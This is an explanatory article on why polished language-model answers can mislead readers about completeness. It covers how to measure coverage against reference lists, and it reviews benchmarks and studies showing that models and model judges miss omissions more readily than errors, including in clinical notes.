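# Fluency as a False Signal of Completeness in Model Answers

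## What must be true for a polished answer to mislead about coverage

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually produce text that reads well, with sound grammar and paragraphs that follow from one another. A well-written answer can still leave out part of what the question called for. Readers may take the quality of the writing as a sign that the answer is complete, and so never look for what is missing.

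Take a tenant who asks a model what to check before signing a lease. Suppose that ten points matter. Penn State's *Lease Review Checklist*, a handout for students who rent near the university, has enough material for such a list:

1. the total cost, including fees the landlord will not refund
2. whether the lease promises a specific apartment
3. when the landlord may enter without notice
4. whether the tenant may sublet
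5. what a guarantor takes on
6. renter's insurance
7. whether the tenant owes a roommate's unpaid rent
8. what happens if the apartment is not ready on the move-in date
9. how to end the lease early
10. whether the landlord's spoken promises appear in the lease

The model's answer gives points 1 to 6 correctly, under neat headings. It leaves out points 7 to 10, and not knowing these can cost a tenant money. Penn State warns that under a "joint and several" lease, the landlord can sue one roommate for rent that another stopped paying. A spoken promise from the landlord before signing has no force unless the lease includes it.

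The tenant cannot find the four missing points by rereading the answer. A reader who doubts a false statement can look it up, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. The headings run from one to six without a gap because the model numbered only the points it wrote. The tenant would need a fuller list from another source to notice the omission, and probably would not have asked the model if they already had one.

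Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *SeekerGym* that "failures are silent" in deep research agents, which are systems that search for sources on a topic and report on them. Their example is an agent that misses the studies on one side of a scientific dispute and concludes that scientists agree. Everything it reports may be true, and the user has no reason to question the conclusion. Their experiments also suggest how much it helps to see where the gaps are. Each model started with only a document's abstract and had to retrieve the document's passages by issuing search queries. In one condition, the model saw only the passages it had found so far. In another, it saw them in their places in the document, with a marker wherever a passage was still missing. Every model tested improved with the markers, and Qwen3-235B went from retrieving 41.0% of the passages of Wikipedia articles to 57.6%.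 A polished answer can mislead about coverage when it has no such markers to show what is missing.

### The terms

*Fluency*, also called "polish" here, is how smooth, grammatical, coherent and well organised a text is. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured it in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* by asking people how far they agreed that a response was "fluent and cohesive".

*Processing fluency* is the ease a reader feels while taking in information. Fluency is a property of the text, whereas processing fluency is the reader's experience, so one can be high when the other is low. A review by Schwarz et al. (2021) lists the coherence of a message as one source of ease, alongside the print font, how much the reader already knows and how well the reader slept. Even furrowing one's brow makes a task feel harder. So a reader can struggle with a well-organised lease guide at midnight,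 and somebody who has rented five apartments can find a clumsy one easy to read.

An *omission* is relevant content that an answer leaves out. A *commission* is content that it adds or gets wrong. The lease answer has four omissions and no commissions. Real answers are less clear-cut. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025), which catalogues errors in models' explanations of privacy policies, includes answers that raise a topic but leave out the specifics, such as which types of data a company collects. It describes omissions as often subtle, since a response may look complete while sticking closely to what the user asked. Similarly, a lease answer might tell the tenant to check the deposit but not mention that a "redecorating fee", which looks much like a deposit, is usually not refunded.

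Measuring any of this takes a *reference list*: the points a complete answer to the question would contain, which somebody draws up independently of the answer. *Coverage* is the share of the reference list that the answer contains (weighted by importance, if the list has weights). For the lease answer it is 6/10, or 0.6. *Perceived coverage* is the share of the relevant points that a reader believes the answer contains. The reader need not be able to name them; "that's about everything" is a belief about coverage. The *overestimate of coverage* is the difference:

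overestimate = perceived coverage − coverage

If an answer covers 60% of what matters, a tenant who thinks it covers 90% overestimates its coverage by 30 percentage points. A tenant who guesses 50% underestimates it by 10 points, and nothing has misled that tenant into thinking the answer is complete.

### Complete for what?

The figure of 0.6 depends on the list of ten, and the list depends on what the tenant is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry distinguishes "mention-some" from "mention-all" readings of a question. In a standard example from the philosophy of language, somebody who asks "Where can one buy an Italian newspaper?" normally wants one shop. An answer that names one shop and omits twenty others still answers the question, so it should not be scored at 1/21.

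The lease question is closer to the mention-all kind, since any single unchecked clause can cost the tenant money. But the purpose could easily be different, and then a short answer that leaves things out can be right. A tenant who is already in the landlord's office and asks for the two things most worth checking should get two things. A tenant who will live alone has no roommate whose rent could go unpaid, so point 7 drops off the list and the same answer scores 6/9. The philosopher H. P. Grice stated the general rule as a maxim of Quantity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives as "Be as informative as required", where the purpose of the conversation determines how much is required.

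*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, notes that researchers' definitions of completeness vary widely. It compared clinicians with language models that graded the chatbots' responses. When the models wrongly flagged a response as incomplete, 50% to 81% of the time it was because of a gap that was not essential. A count of missing points means little unless someone has specified who needs the answer and why.

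Grice's work also explains how an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. Listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker chose to say. If a tenant asks a knowledgeable friend what to check in a lease and the friend names six things, it is natural for the tenant to conclude that the friend knows of nothing else important. The conclusion is not automatic, and the same encyclopedia entry describes at length how Grice's principles predict implications that nobody actually draws. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance. Any hiring committee would understand the implied criticism, because it knows what such a letter should contain and sees what is missing. The tenant can't spot omissions this way without knowing what an answer about leases should contain.

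### Four links

The claim that polish misleads readers about coverage is really four claims in a row:

- The answer omits something that matters for the reader's purpose.
- The reader believes that the answer covers it, or at least that nothing important is missing.
- Polish makes that belief stronger than it would be if the same content came in rougher prose.
- The reader acts on the belief, for instance by ending the search and signing.

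Evidence for any one of these does very little for the others.

Omission is the easiest to check, because checking it takes only a reference list and an answer. Kim and colleagues found that their best approach retrieved 42.5% of the passages of Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of the passages of machine-learning surveys. This is decent evidence that models can search for material and miss more than half of it. It is weaker evidence about the tenant, because the task was retrieval with a fixed number of queries, and a passage in an encyclopedia is not necessarily something a reader needs. The six models, including GPT-4o-mini, were also older or smaller than the leading models of 2026.

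Counting omissions doesn't show whether the reader believes the answer is complete. The tenant may read the six headings as a starting point and assume there is more to find, so someone has to ask what the tenant believes.

Measuring the effect of polish requires comparing a polished answer with a clumsy one that makes the same points. Suppose that readers of the polished lease answer put its coverage at 0.90 on average, and that readers of a clumsy version with the same six points put it at 0.85. Both groups overestimate badly, by 0.30 and 0.25, but polish accounts for only 0.05 of the error. The rest would come from something else, perhaps trust in the product or ignorance of leases. Researchers who tested only the polished version would find an overestimate of 0.30 and could easily make the mistake of attributing all of it to the prose. With these numbers, making the writing plainer would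 barely help.

People don't always act on their belief that an answer is complete. A tenant who mistakenly believes this may still take the lease to a legal clinic, and then the mistake does no harm. People also stop searching for other reasons. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), one participant stopped after a single query to Perplexity, an AI search engine, feeling that the first explanation was "enough information". Although this resembles the tenant's mistake, the participant also claimed to understand the topic well already, from using AI tools a lot, and didn't mention how well the explanation read. Another participant gave up early because the answers seemed repetitive.

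### Why polish might have been a reasonable sign

Readers may infer coverage from good prose because that inference used to be slightly reliable. What follows is an argument rather than a finding, because the relevant studies concern job applications and scientific papers, and none of them measured what readers believe an answer covers.

The argument borrows from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. As *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarises it, a signal is more credible the more time, effort or reputation the sender gives up to produce it. The signal is informative because it is harder for some senders to produce than for others. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this to job applications. In their version, able workers find it easier to put in effort than weaker workers do, so they put in more, and employers can learn something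 about ability from the result.

Before language models, a lease guide's polish was a reasonable but rough sign that it covered the subject thoroughly. Writing a guide that flowed, with the topics in a sensible order, took hours. Sorting the topics under headings also made the author go over the subject, and so more likely to come across the clause about roommates. The sign was rough because a good copywriter could always write smooth paragraphs about leases after reading one web page.

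Suppose half of all lease guides are thorough, and 60% of the thorough ones are polished but only 20% of the patchy ones are. The chance that a polished guide is thorough is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. Now suppose a model writes the guides, and half are still thorough, but 95% of both kinds are polished. The chance that a polished guide is thorough falls to 50%, the same as for any guide, so the polish no longer helps a reader judge thoroughness, even though it looks the same.

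Something like this has happened in at least one market. Galdin and Silbert studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire for one-off tasks and bids for these jobs ran from 30 to 250 dollars. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring an application one standard deviation better to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding 26 dollars less. Better-tailored applications generally took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

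*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more complex writing went with a higher chance of peer-reviewed publication in preprints without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance in AI-assisted ones. This finding is less relevant to fluency than it seems, because the study measured complexity with an inverted readability formula. Long sentences and long words raise the score, so a high score indicates something close to the opposite of easy reading. The evidence is also correlational.

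The closest evidence from model answers themselves is an audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues in early 2023. Responses that people rated as more fluent tended to be less well supported by their own citations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is likely because some engines copied closely from their sources, which made their citations accurate but their answers awkward. Citation support differs from coverage, and these systems are old, but readers who judged the answers by their prose would have misjudged how well the citations supported them.

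Polish misleads readers about coverage only if they haven't learned to discount it. Once language models arrived, employers on Freelancer.com were no longer willing to pay much extra for a well-tailored application. If tenants have likewise learned to discount a chatbot's good prose, polish no longer raises their estimate of coverage, and that part of the claim fails. But tenants get less feedback to learn from than employers, who find out within weeks whether a hired worker can code. A tenant discovers the missing clause when a roommate moves out, if at all, and may never connect it with the answer.

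## Measuring what an answer leaves out

Measuring how much a reader overestimates an answer's coverage requires knowing the actual coverage. This was easy to calculate for the lease answer, which covered six of ten points. It is harder to decide what the ten points are, and to do so before reading the answer so that it doesn't influence the list.

The first step is to write down the question and what the reader wants it for. Here, a student who plans to share an apartment with two roommates wants to know what to check before signing. Then someone builds the reference list, from published guides or with an expert's help, without having read the answer. Six tidy headings are a tempting place to start a list, and a list that starts there will probably lack the same things the answer lacks. Each point then gets a weight for how much it matters to this reader. Only now does anyone open the answer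 and go down the list, marking each point 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is the weight of the covered points divided by the total weight:

coverage = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of point i and xᵢ is its mark.

Some points are hard to mark as either 1 or 0. For example, an answer might mention subletting but get the rule wrong. A 1 would hide the error, while a 0 alone would not distinguish it from an omission. A workable approach is to give half-covered and wrong points a 0 and count false statements separately. The person marking should settle on an approach before starting, because it is tempting to be generous to a well-written answer.

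### The lease answer with weights

Suppose a housing adviser gives a weight of 3 to the four points that could cost this tenant most: the total cost (point 1), a roommate's unpaid rent (7), ending the lease early (9) and the landlord's spoken promises (10). The other six points each get a weight of 1, so the total is 18. The answer contains point 1, worth 3, and points 2 to 6, worth 5 in total, so its coverage is 8/18, or 0.44. The answer includes six of the ten points but less than half of the weight, because it omits three of the four heavy points.

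The score also moves when the list does:

| Reference list | Equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten points | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| The tenant lives alone, so point 7 drops out | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Two extra points of weight 1 (repairs, rent increases), both missing from the answer | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Point 1 split into rent, deposit and fees, all present in the answer | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/18 = 0.44 |

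The last row shows one practical advantage of weights. Splitting a point into three credits the answer with two more points for the same content, so its coverage rises if all points have equal weight. If the three parts share the original weight of 3, coverage stays the same.

The same answer's coverage ranges from 0.40 to 0.67 depending on the list, so a tenant who believes it covers 90% of what matters overestimates by 23 to 50 percentage points. Comparisons between versions of an answer depend less on the list. If a polished version and a clumsy version make the same six points, they have the same coverage on any given list, so the choice of list can't cause a difference between their readers' overestimates.

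### Three ways to match automatically

Marking an answer against ten points by hand takes a few minutes, but marking hundreds of answers against hundreds of points calls for software. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to automate the task. All three replace the handwritten list with a set of background texts, on the assumption that these texts contain the key information. A language model sorts the relevant facts in the texts into those the answer covers and those it misses. The score is the share of these facts that the answer covers, which is the coverage formula with equal weights.

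The first method uses entailment, where one statement guarantees the truth of another. The model breaks both the answer and the background texts into single statements and discards background statements that have little to do with the question. It then checks pairs of statements. If the lease answer includes "You may sublet only with the landlord's written consent", that entails a guide's statement that subletting requires permission, which therefore counts as covered. Any background statement that nothing in the answer entails counts as missing. The number of pairs grows quickly. For an answer with 20 statements and texts with 50, Dejl and colleagues' formula gives 4,450 checks. In each check, the model gets two statements without their context.

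In the question-and-answer method, the model writes questions that the texts and the lease answer address, such as "Who pays if a roommate stops paying?" It answers each question from every text and again from the lease answer. If one of the texts contains an answer and the lease answer doesn't, the lease answer has left out that fact. This method saves a great deal of work because the model only has to compare answers to the same question. The model can also use the surrounding text when it answers.

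The third method gives a model the user's question, the background texts and the answer in one prompt, and asks it to list what the answer covers and what it misses.

Asking directly did surprisingly well. When Dejl and colleagues checked each method's output by hand on the same 50 examples, the lists of covered and missing facts were fully correct 88% of the time for asking directly, 66% for question and answer, and 48% for entailment. But the average performance of asking directly varied more across five models, with a standard deviation of 0.044, compared with 0.009 for question and answer. On a second dataset, which had longer texts, question and answer did better than asking directly with three of the five models. A manual check with one of those three found that asking directly sometimes failed to recognise a fact that the answer had put in different words.

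Someone who can check a model against human marking should probably ask it directly what an answer leaves out, while someone who expects to switch models has a reason to prefer the question-and-answer method. The background texts make the job easier with either method. Without them, a model judge often misses omissions altogether.

Dejl and colleagues then used the two better methods to score five open-weight models on 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each model received summaries of three web pages and an instruction to be comprehensive. The best, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.83 when the judge answered directly and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method. The worst, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.73 and 0.66. Both methods ranked the same models best and worst, but their scores for the same answers differed by 7 to 12 percentage points. Dejl and colleagues think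 this is because the question-and-answer method divides the texts into more facts, so the difference resembles the one in the last row of the lease table.

### How much current systems leave out

Those models omitted between a sixth and a third of the relevant facts even when given the sources. Models omit more on harder tasks.

Omissions are easiest to measure in questions whose full answer is a known set. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,600 such questions, generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One asks which directors have worked with the actress Saoirse Ronan on two or more films. The questions call for every correct name, so a missing one is hard to dismiss as unimportant. With a tool for searching Wikipedia, GPT-5 had an average precision of 0.93, meaning that nearly all the names it gave were right. Its average recall, the share of the correct names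 that it found, was 0.71. When a question contained an ambiguous name, such as a title that several films share, precision was 0.91 and recall only 0.48. A reader who looked up each name in such an answer would typically find few mistakes but would still be missing about half the list.

Long reports show the same pattern. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write equivalents of 96 published survey papers, mostly in computer science. It gave the models the papers that each original survey cited, so that a failed search could not explain a gap. Models drafted a checklist from each original, and six experts edited and screened the checklists, which average about 200 items.

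Zhang and colleagues score omissions separately from errors. A correct item earns 1, an omitted item 0 and a wrong item −1. They also set a "good enough" threshold for each group of items, since a good survey need not mention every method in its field. With a threshold of 8 out of 10, the lease answer, which has six correct points, would score 6/8, or 0.75. If one of those points were wrong, it would score (5 − 1)/8, or 0.50.

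Even with that allowance, the best result was 37.0%, from GPT-5.2 working in separate stages of planning, reading selected papers in full, and writing. That figure excludes 37 tasks in which the model failed to write out its final text; across all 96 tasks, it scored 33.3%. About 95% of the checklist content it included was correct. The original surveys scored 96.1% by the same procedure, so faulty marking does not explain the low scores. The checklists do favour the originals, because they list what those surveys cover. Every model also began from summaries of the papers, which may have omitted some of the details on the checklist.

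In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems, this time with search included. They chose 48 Wikipedia articles across 24 subject areas and followed links up to three steps from each to build a tree of related facts. The tree for roguelikes, a genre of dungeon games, leads to the 1980 game *Rogue*, then to the programmer Ken Arnold, then to the screen-display software he wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 selected three groups of ten branches from each tree, wrote a research question for each group, and turned every link into a scoring item. The systems saw only the resulting 144 questions, not the 44,102 scoring items, which averaged about 306 per question.

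Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the reports. Huang and colleagues gave no credit for partly satisfied items because this made the model's marks agree better with human-reviewed ones, though two grades are easier to agree on than three. They then combined the marks into a score for breadth, which weights the ten branches equally, and one for depth, which is higher when a report follows a chain of facts. Overall coverage is the square root of the product of the two scores.

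This elaborate weighting scheme seems to have been worthwhile. Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the combined score, but only 0.597 with the plain share of items covered.

Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.04%. The other 15 systems scored between 32.00% and 50.98%. Length did not reliably predict the score. Perplexity Sonar Deep Research averaged about 9,000 words and scored 46.06%, while Grok 4.5 averaged about 1,700 words and scored 50.98%.

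Readers did not necessarily need everything covered by the 43% of scoring items that the best system missed. Four fifths of the items are three links away from the topic. One that a report on roguelikes failed to satisfy was about later versions of the game *Hack*, some of which used graphical tiles. A question about the temperance movement asks for an account "without simply listing every organization or figure involved", yet every scoring item is about a link between two particular Wikipedia entries.

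A second measurement from Huang and colleagues bears more directly on polished answers. For 24 questions and seven models, they scored the material each model had collected before writing, and then scored its report. The reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the items that the collected material had covered fully. The best model kept 65.6% of these items and the worst 36.4%. Reports dropped details most often. Depending on the model, they kept 66% to 90% of the items one link from the topic, but only 16% to 46% of those three links away.

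Some of these omissions are ordinary editing. Any writer leaves out some notes, the reports were fairly short, and an item no longer covered in full may still have been mentioned in part. But readers get only the finished report, so they can't tell whether the system never found a missing fact or found it and left it out.

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the developer MiroMind, includes a model's rating of how fully a report reflects the main findings of the system's research. On 70 text-only tasks, the 13 systems scored between 59.6 and 87.0 out of 100, so none carried its findings over in full. One of MiroMind's own systems scored highest, so the ranking deserves some caution.

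Models also miss material when they search. In tests by Ji and colleagues, 71% of GPT-5's failures involved correct names that never appeared in the pages it retrieved. A developer who wants more complete answers therefore needs to measure both the search and the writing, because better searching doesn't stop a model from leaving out facts it has found.

### Major and subtle omissions

Two answers with the same coverage can fail their readers in different ways. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied what scientists object to in model answers about their own papers. Two experts wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers, and the research team sorted the problems into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists then tried the schema on their own papers.

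The schema puts incomplete answers in a separate category from incorrect ones, because an answer can be "correct but incomplete". An omission is major if the answer leaves out a whole section, a whole paper or the main point. In one example, the system was asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach and discussed computational efficiency and complexity in general terms. It never mentioned the paper's central point, that the number of data combinations grows exponentially.

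An answer with a subtle omission gives the right outline but lacks the details that make it usable. Another question was how researchers had tested a microphone's performance before deploying it. The answer correctly named four kinds of measurement but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test environment. The experts considered the description inaccurate without these details, since the results depend on them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that subtle omissions can be as harmful as major ones because the answer appears informative enough.

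The system ran on Mixtral, a small and old model, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current products. The distinction is still useful for anyone writing a reference list, because a coarse list misses subtle omissions. The answer gets full marks if the list has one point, "how the microphone was tested", but misses all three if the list has separate points for the settings, the equipment and the environment.

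### On topic and still incomplete

Developers often use an automatic relevance score instead, which doesn't need a reference list. But this score can't detect what an answer leaves out. Everything in the lease answer is relevant, even though four points are missing.

In *Relevance is not enough*, Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared the relevance and completeness of answers from a system that responds to residents' questions about water quality. Two annotators rated 648 answers for completeness on a five-point scale. A complete answer had to give residents what they needed to understand the issue and its significance, and acknowledge what remained uncertain. An answer that gave a correct lead reading but didn't explain whether the level was harmful was incomplete.

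Relevance scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings of completeness, with correlations of 0.05 for the relevance of the answer and 0.09 for the relevance of the retrieved text. Together, the two scores explained about 1% of the variation in the ratings. An off-the-shelf model judge instructed to rate completeness reached a correlation of 0.41, and one that Nakarmi and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached 0.73. The study covers one subject and one system, but a developer who reports high relevance has not shown that answers are complete.

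The annotators judged each answer as a whole instead of checking it against a list of points, so the human ratings are not coverage scores, and the annotators may themselves have mistaken fluency for completeness. For instance, they marked answers down for unexplained jargon, which is partly a matter of how an answer reads.

Nakarmi and colleagues had a model rewrite the same claims in the voice of a "caring neighbor", which raised the average readability score from 36 to between 51 and 52. Completeness ratings did not change significantly. This is slight evidence against the idea that easier prose makes an answer seem fuller, at least for annotators with explicit criteria. It may not apply to residents who want to know whether to drink the water and have no such criteria.

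### Whose list?

All of these scores are affected by errors and gaps in the list of facts they use. Dejl and colleagues accept that nobody can, in practice, draw up a definitive set of facts that an answer should contain, so they measure against chosen texts. An answer that omits roommates loses no marks if the chosen guides all omit them too, but it does lose marks for leaving out a false claim that a guide contains. Even the questions with known answer sets have this problem, because Wikidata has missing and outdated entries. When annotators checked a sample of the unambiguous questions from Ji and colleagues, they judged 91.6% of the reference answers correct.

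Scores can change when a different model writes the list. Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the trees, questions and scoring items for ten cases, and Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.84% to 40.20%. Kimi also wrote new questions, so the new items may not account for the whole drop. Claude still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 0.87 to 0.34 standard deviations, possibly because a list written by a Claude model favours what Claude models tend to include. Ten cases are too few to be sure, but the possibility is a good reason not to let a model write the list for its own answers.

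People also differ in what they find wrong with an answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had experts and a model developer describe the problems in the same answers. Their descriptions covered 49 kinds of error, only 20 of which both sides identified. For an answer about trial runs of a set of microphones, the developer noted that crucial information was missing, while the expert specified that the answer had left out the main test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the equipment. A non-expert's reference list would probably have left out that test too.

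Experts can also disagree without either being wrong. A lawyer who defends tenants against eviction and an adviser who helps students find rooms would weight the lease points differently, and might not choose the same ten. One way to handle this is to have two people write lists separately, then report the answer's coverage of the points they share and of all the points either named. Suppose they agree on eight points, and the answer includes five of them. Each person also lists two points the other doesn't, and the answer includes one of those four. Coverage is then 5/8, or 0.63, on the shared list and 6/12, or 0.50, on the combined one. If the answer makes a good point neither person thought of, they can add it, as long as they then score every other answer against the longer list.

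## Why reviewers and model judges miss omissions

Reviewers can check an answer for errors by looking up each statement in it, but to find omissions they must first list for themselves what the answer should include.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is for language models to list every item that fits a rule than to judge items one at a time. In one test, a model saw a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged each word separately or wrote out every word that fit. Both tasks were scored by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest model scored 0.60 at judging and 0.26 at listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. The models understood the rule, because they could turn it into a working program almost perfectly, but they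 had trouble producing the whole set and stopping at the right point.

The same weakness appeared when models reviewed answer keys with planted errors. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. For a frontier model the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.5, so better models have a much smaller gap. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before it answered also closed the gap between judging and listing in a test with a simple rule, but no simple rule generates everything a tenant should check in a lease.

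When reviewers catch false statements more often than omissions, omissions become a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a draft has four false statements and four omissions, and a reviewer catches 60% of the false statements but 10% of the omissions. After corrections, the draft has on average 1.6 false statements and 3.6 omissions. It is more accurate and probably reads better, but almost 70% of its remaining flaws are omissions, which readers can't see.

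Omissions are also hard to spot in code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 coding agent to fix problems in software projects. Of these, 101 were defective, 76 of them because of omissions. One fix checked whether a value was in (True, False). Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the code still accepted the number 1 and failed the project's official test. The check looks sensible, and a reviewer has to think of the number 1 to find the fault.

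### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests models on what looks like an easy version of the task. The model receives an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. For poems, the prompt describes a student who is reciting from memory and may have skipped some lines. The 4,302 examples also include number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The input, including both versions, averages only about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

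These are the F1 scores, in percent, of five of the models:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

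Models found added text much more easily than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Part of the difference may come from the text they inserted, since a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem and even more in code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism. As a model processes text, it compares a query with a key for each token in its input and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so the model has nothing there to attend to. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where lines are missing and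 how many, which would help even a reader without an attention mechanism.

Reasoning before answering improved scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per example. Fu and colleagues think the models may have been rebuilding the original document to compare it with the copy. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single important omission may be especially hard to catch.

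The models in the table are old. AbsenceBench's leaderboard page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still covers only the original 14, so it doesn't directly measure the leading models of 2026. A current model that can run code could also solve the task with an ordinary file-comparison program. But that requires the complete original, and a tenant who asks about leases has no complete answer to compare against.

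### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model judges on a more realistic problem. AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes. In three published audits cited in the study, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes. Developers commonly check the notes with a model judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The study comes from Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools and designed one of the methods the study recommends. Fox and colleagues have released the test notes, the prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so others can check their work.

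The dataset contains 500 pairs of clinical notes. Models first listed the facts that each transcript established, then repaired a note until it contained the important ones. Each pair consists of this clean note and a copy with exactly one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it has an added or altered one. Deleting a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat facts. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

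The judge scores the clean and the flawed note separately. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.50. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs, which differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information as well as unsupported claims, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it ran once or eight times. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

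In real use, the judge has to assess a single note without a clean version to compare it with. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Some yes-or-no judges flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

Most of these results come from one family of GPT models, run without extended reasoning. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, one of the designs scored 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.68 on omissions. It flagged only 19.9% of notes with an omission, but this is clearly better than guessing because it flagged just 2.1% of clean notes. The detection rate therefore depends on the model, but both families did worse on omissions than on added or altered content.

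*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, which compared model judges with clinicians on chatbot answers, offers some independent support. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, the model judges also did little better than chance at assessing completeness, and changing the prompts mostly affected how readily they flagged answers.

### Remedies that failed

Asking about completeness, asking for a score and asking eight times each made the judge slightly better at telling a complete note from its counterpart with an omission. But none of these methods let the judge identify notes with omissions without too many false alarms. Telling it to look for omissions mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing.

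Fox and colleagues also edited the prompt of a judge that Composo runs in production. The original prompt included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". After they deleted it, the share of notes with an omission that the judge flagged fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, so the instruction helped, but detection was still modest for that many false alarms.

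Finally, an optimiser called GEPA rewrote the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on what went wrong, and keeps the rewrite if it scores better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes. Anyone who tunes a judge on a few dozen examples could easily be misled by a gain like this.

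### List first, then check

What did help was to replace the open question with many closed ones. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this list-then-check method.

The first is a pipeline that begins with a model listing the important facts in the transcript. The model doesn't see the note, so the note can't influence the list. Another model removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

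The second version uses a single prompt, written by GEPA, that instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It performed badly at first because the judge had no room to reason, but with a larger reasoning budget it became the best detector in the study. The detector flags a note if at least two of three runs score it below ten out of ten.

The table compares both versions with two of the ordinary judges. The real notes came from three commercial scribes. A separate panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of those notes and found no problem in another 174.

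| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Clean test notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known problem flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge (score, eight runs) | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Yes-or-no judge, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% | not tested | not tested |
| List-then-check pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List-then-check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

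These rates are too low for a clean result to be very reassuring. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission and the rates on the test notes apply. The single prompt would flag about 74 of those 200 and about 50 of the other 800. Of the roughly 876 notes that pass, about 126 (14%) would still have an omission, compared with 20% of notes before the check.

Both versions flagged far more of the real notes, with or without omissions. Those notes are generally less complete, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. The single prompt ran only once per real note. After Fox and colleagues lowered its threshold to suit these notes, it flagged 32.2% of those with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A developer using the method would have to set the threshold again for each product.

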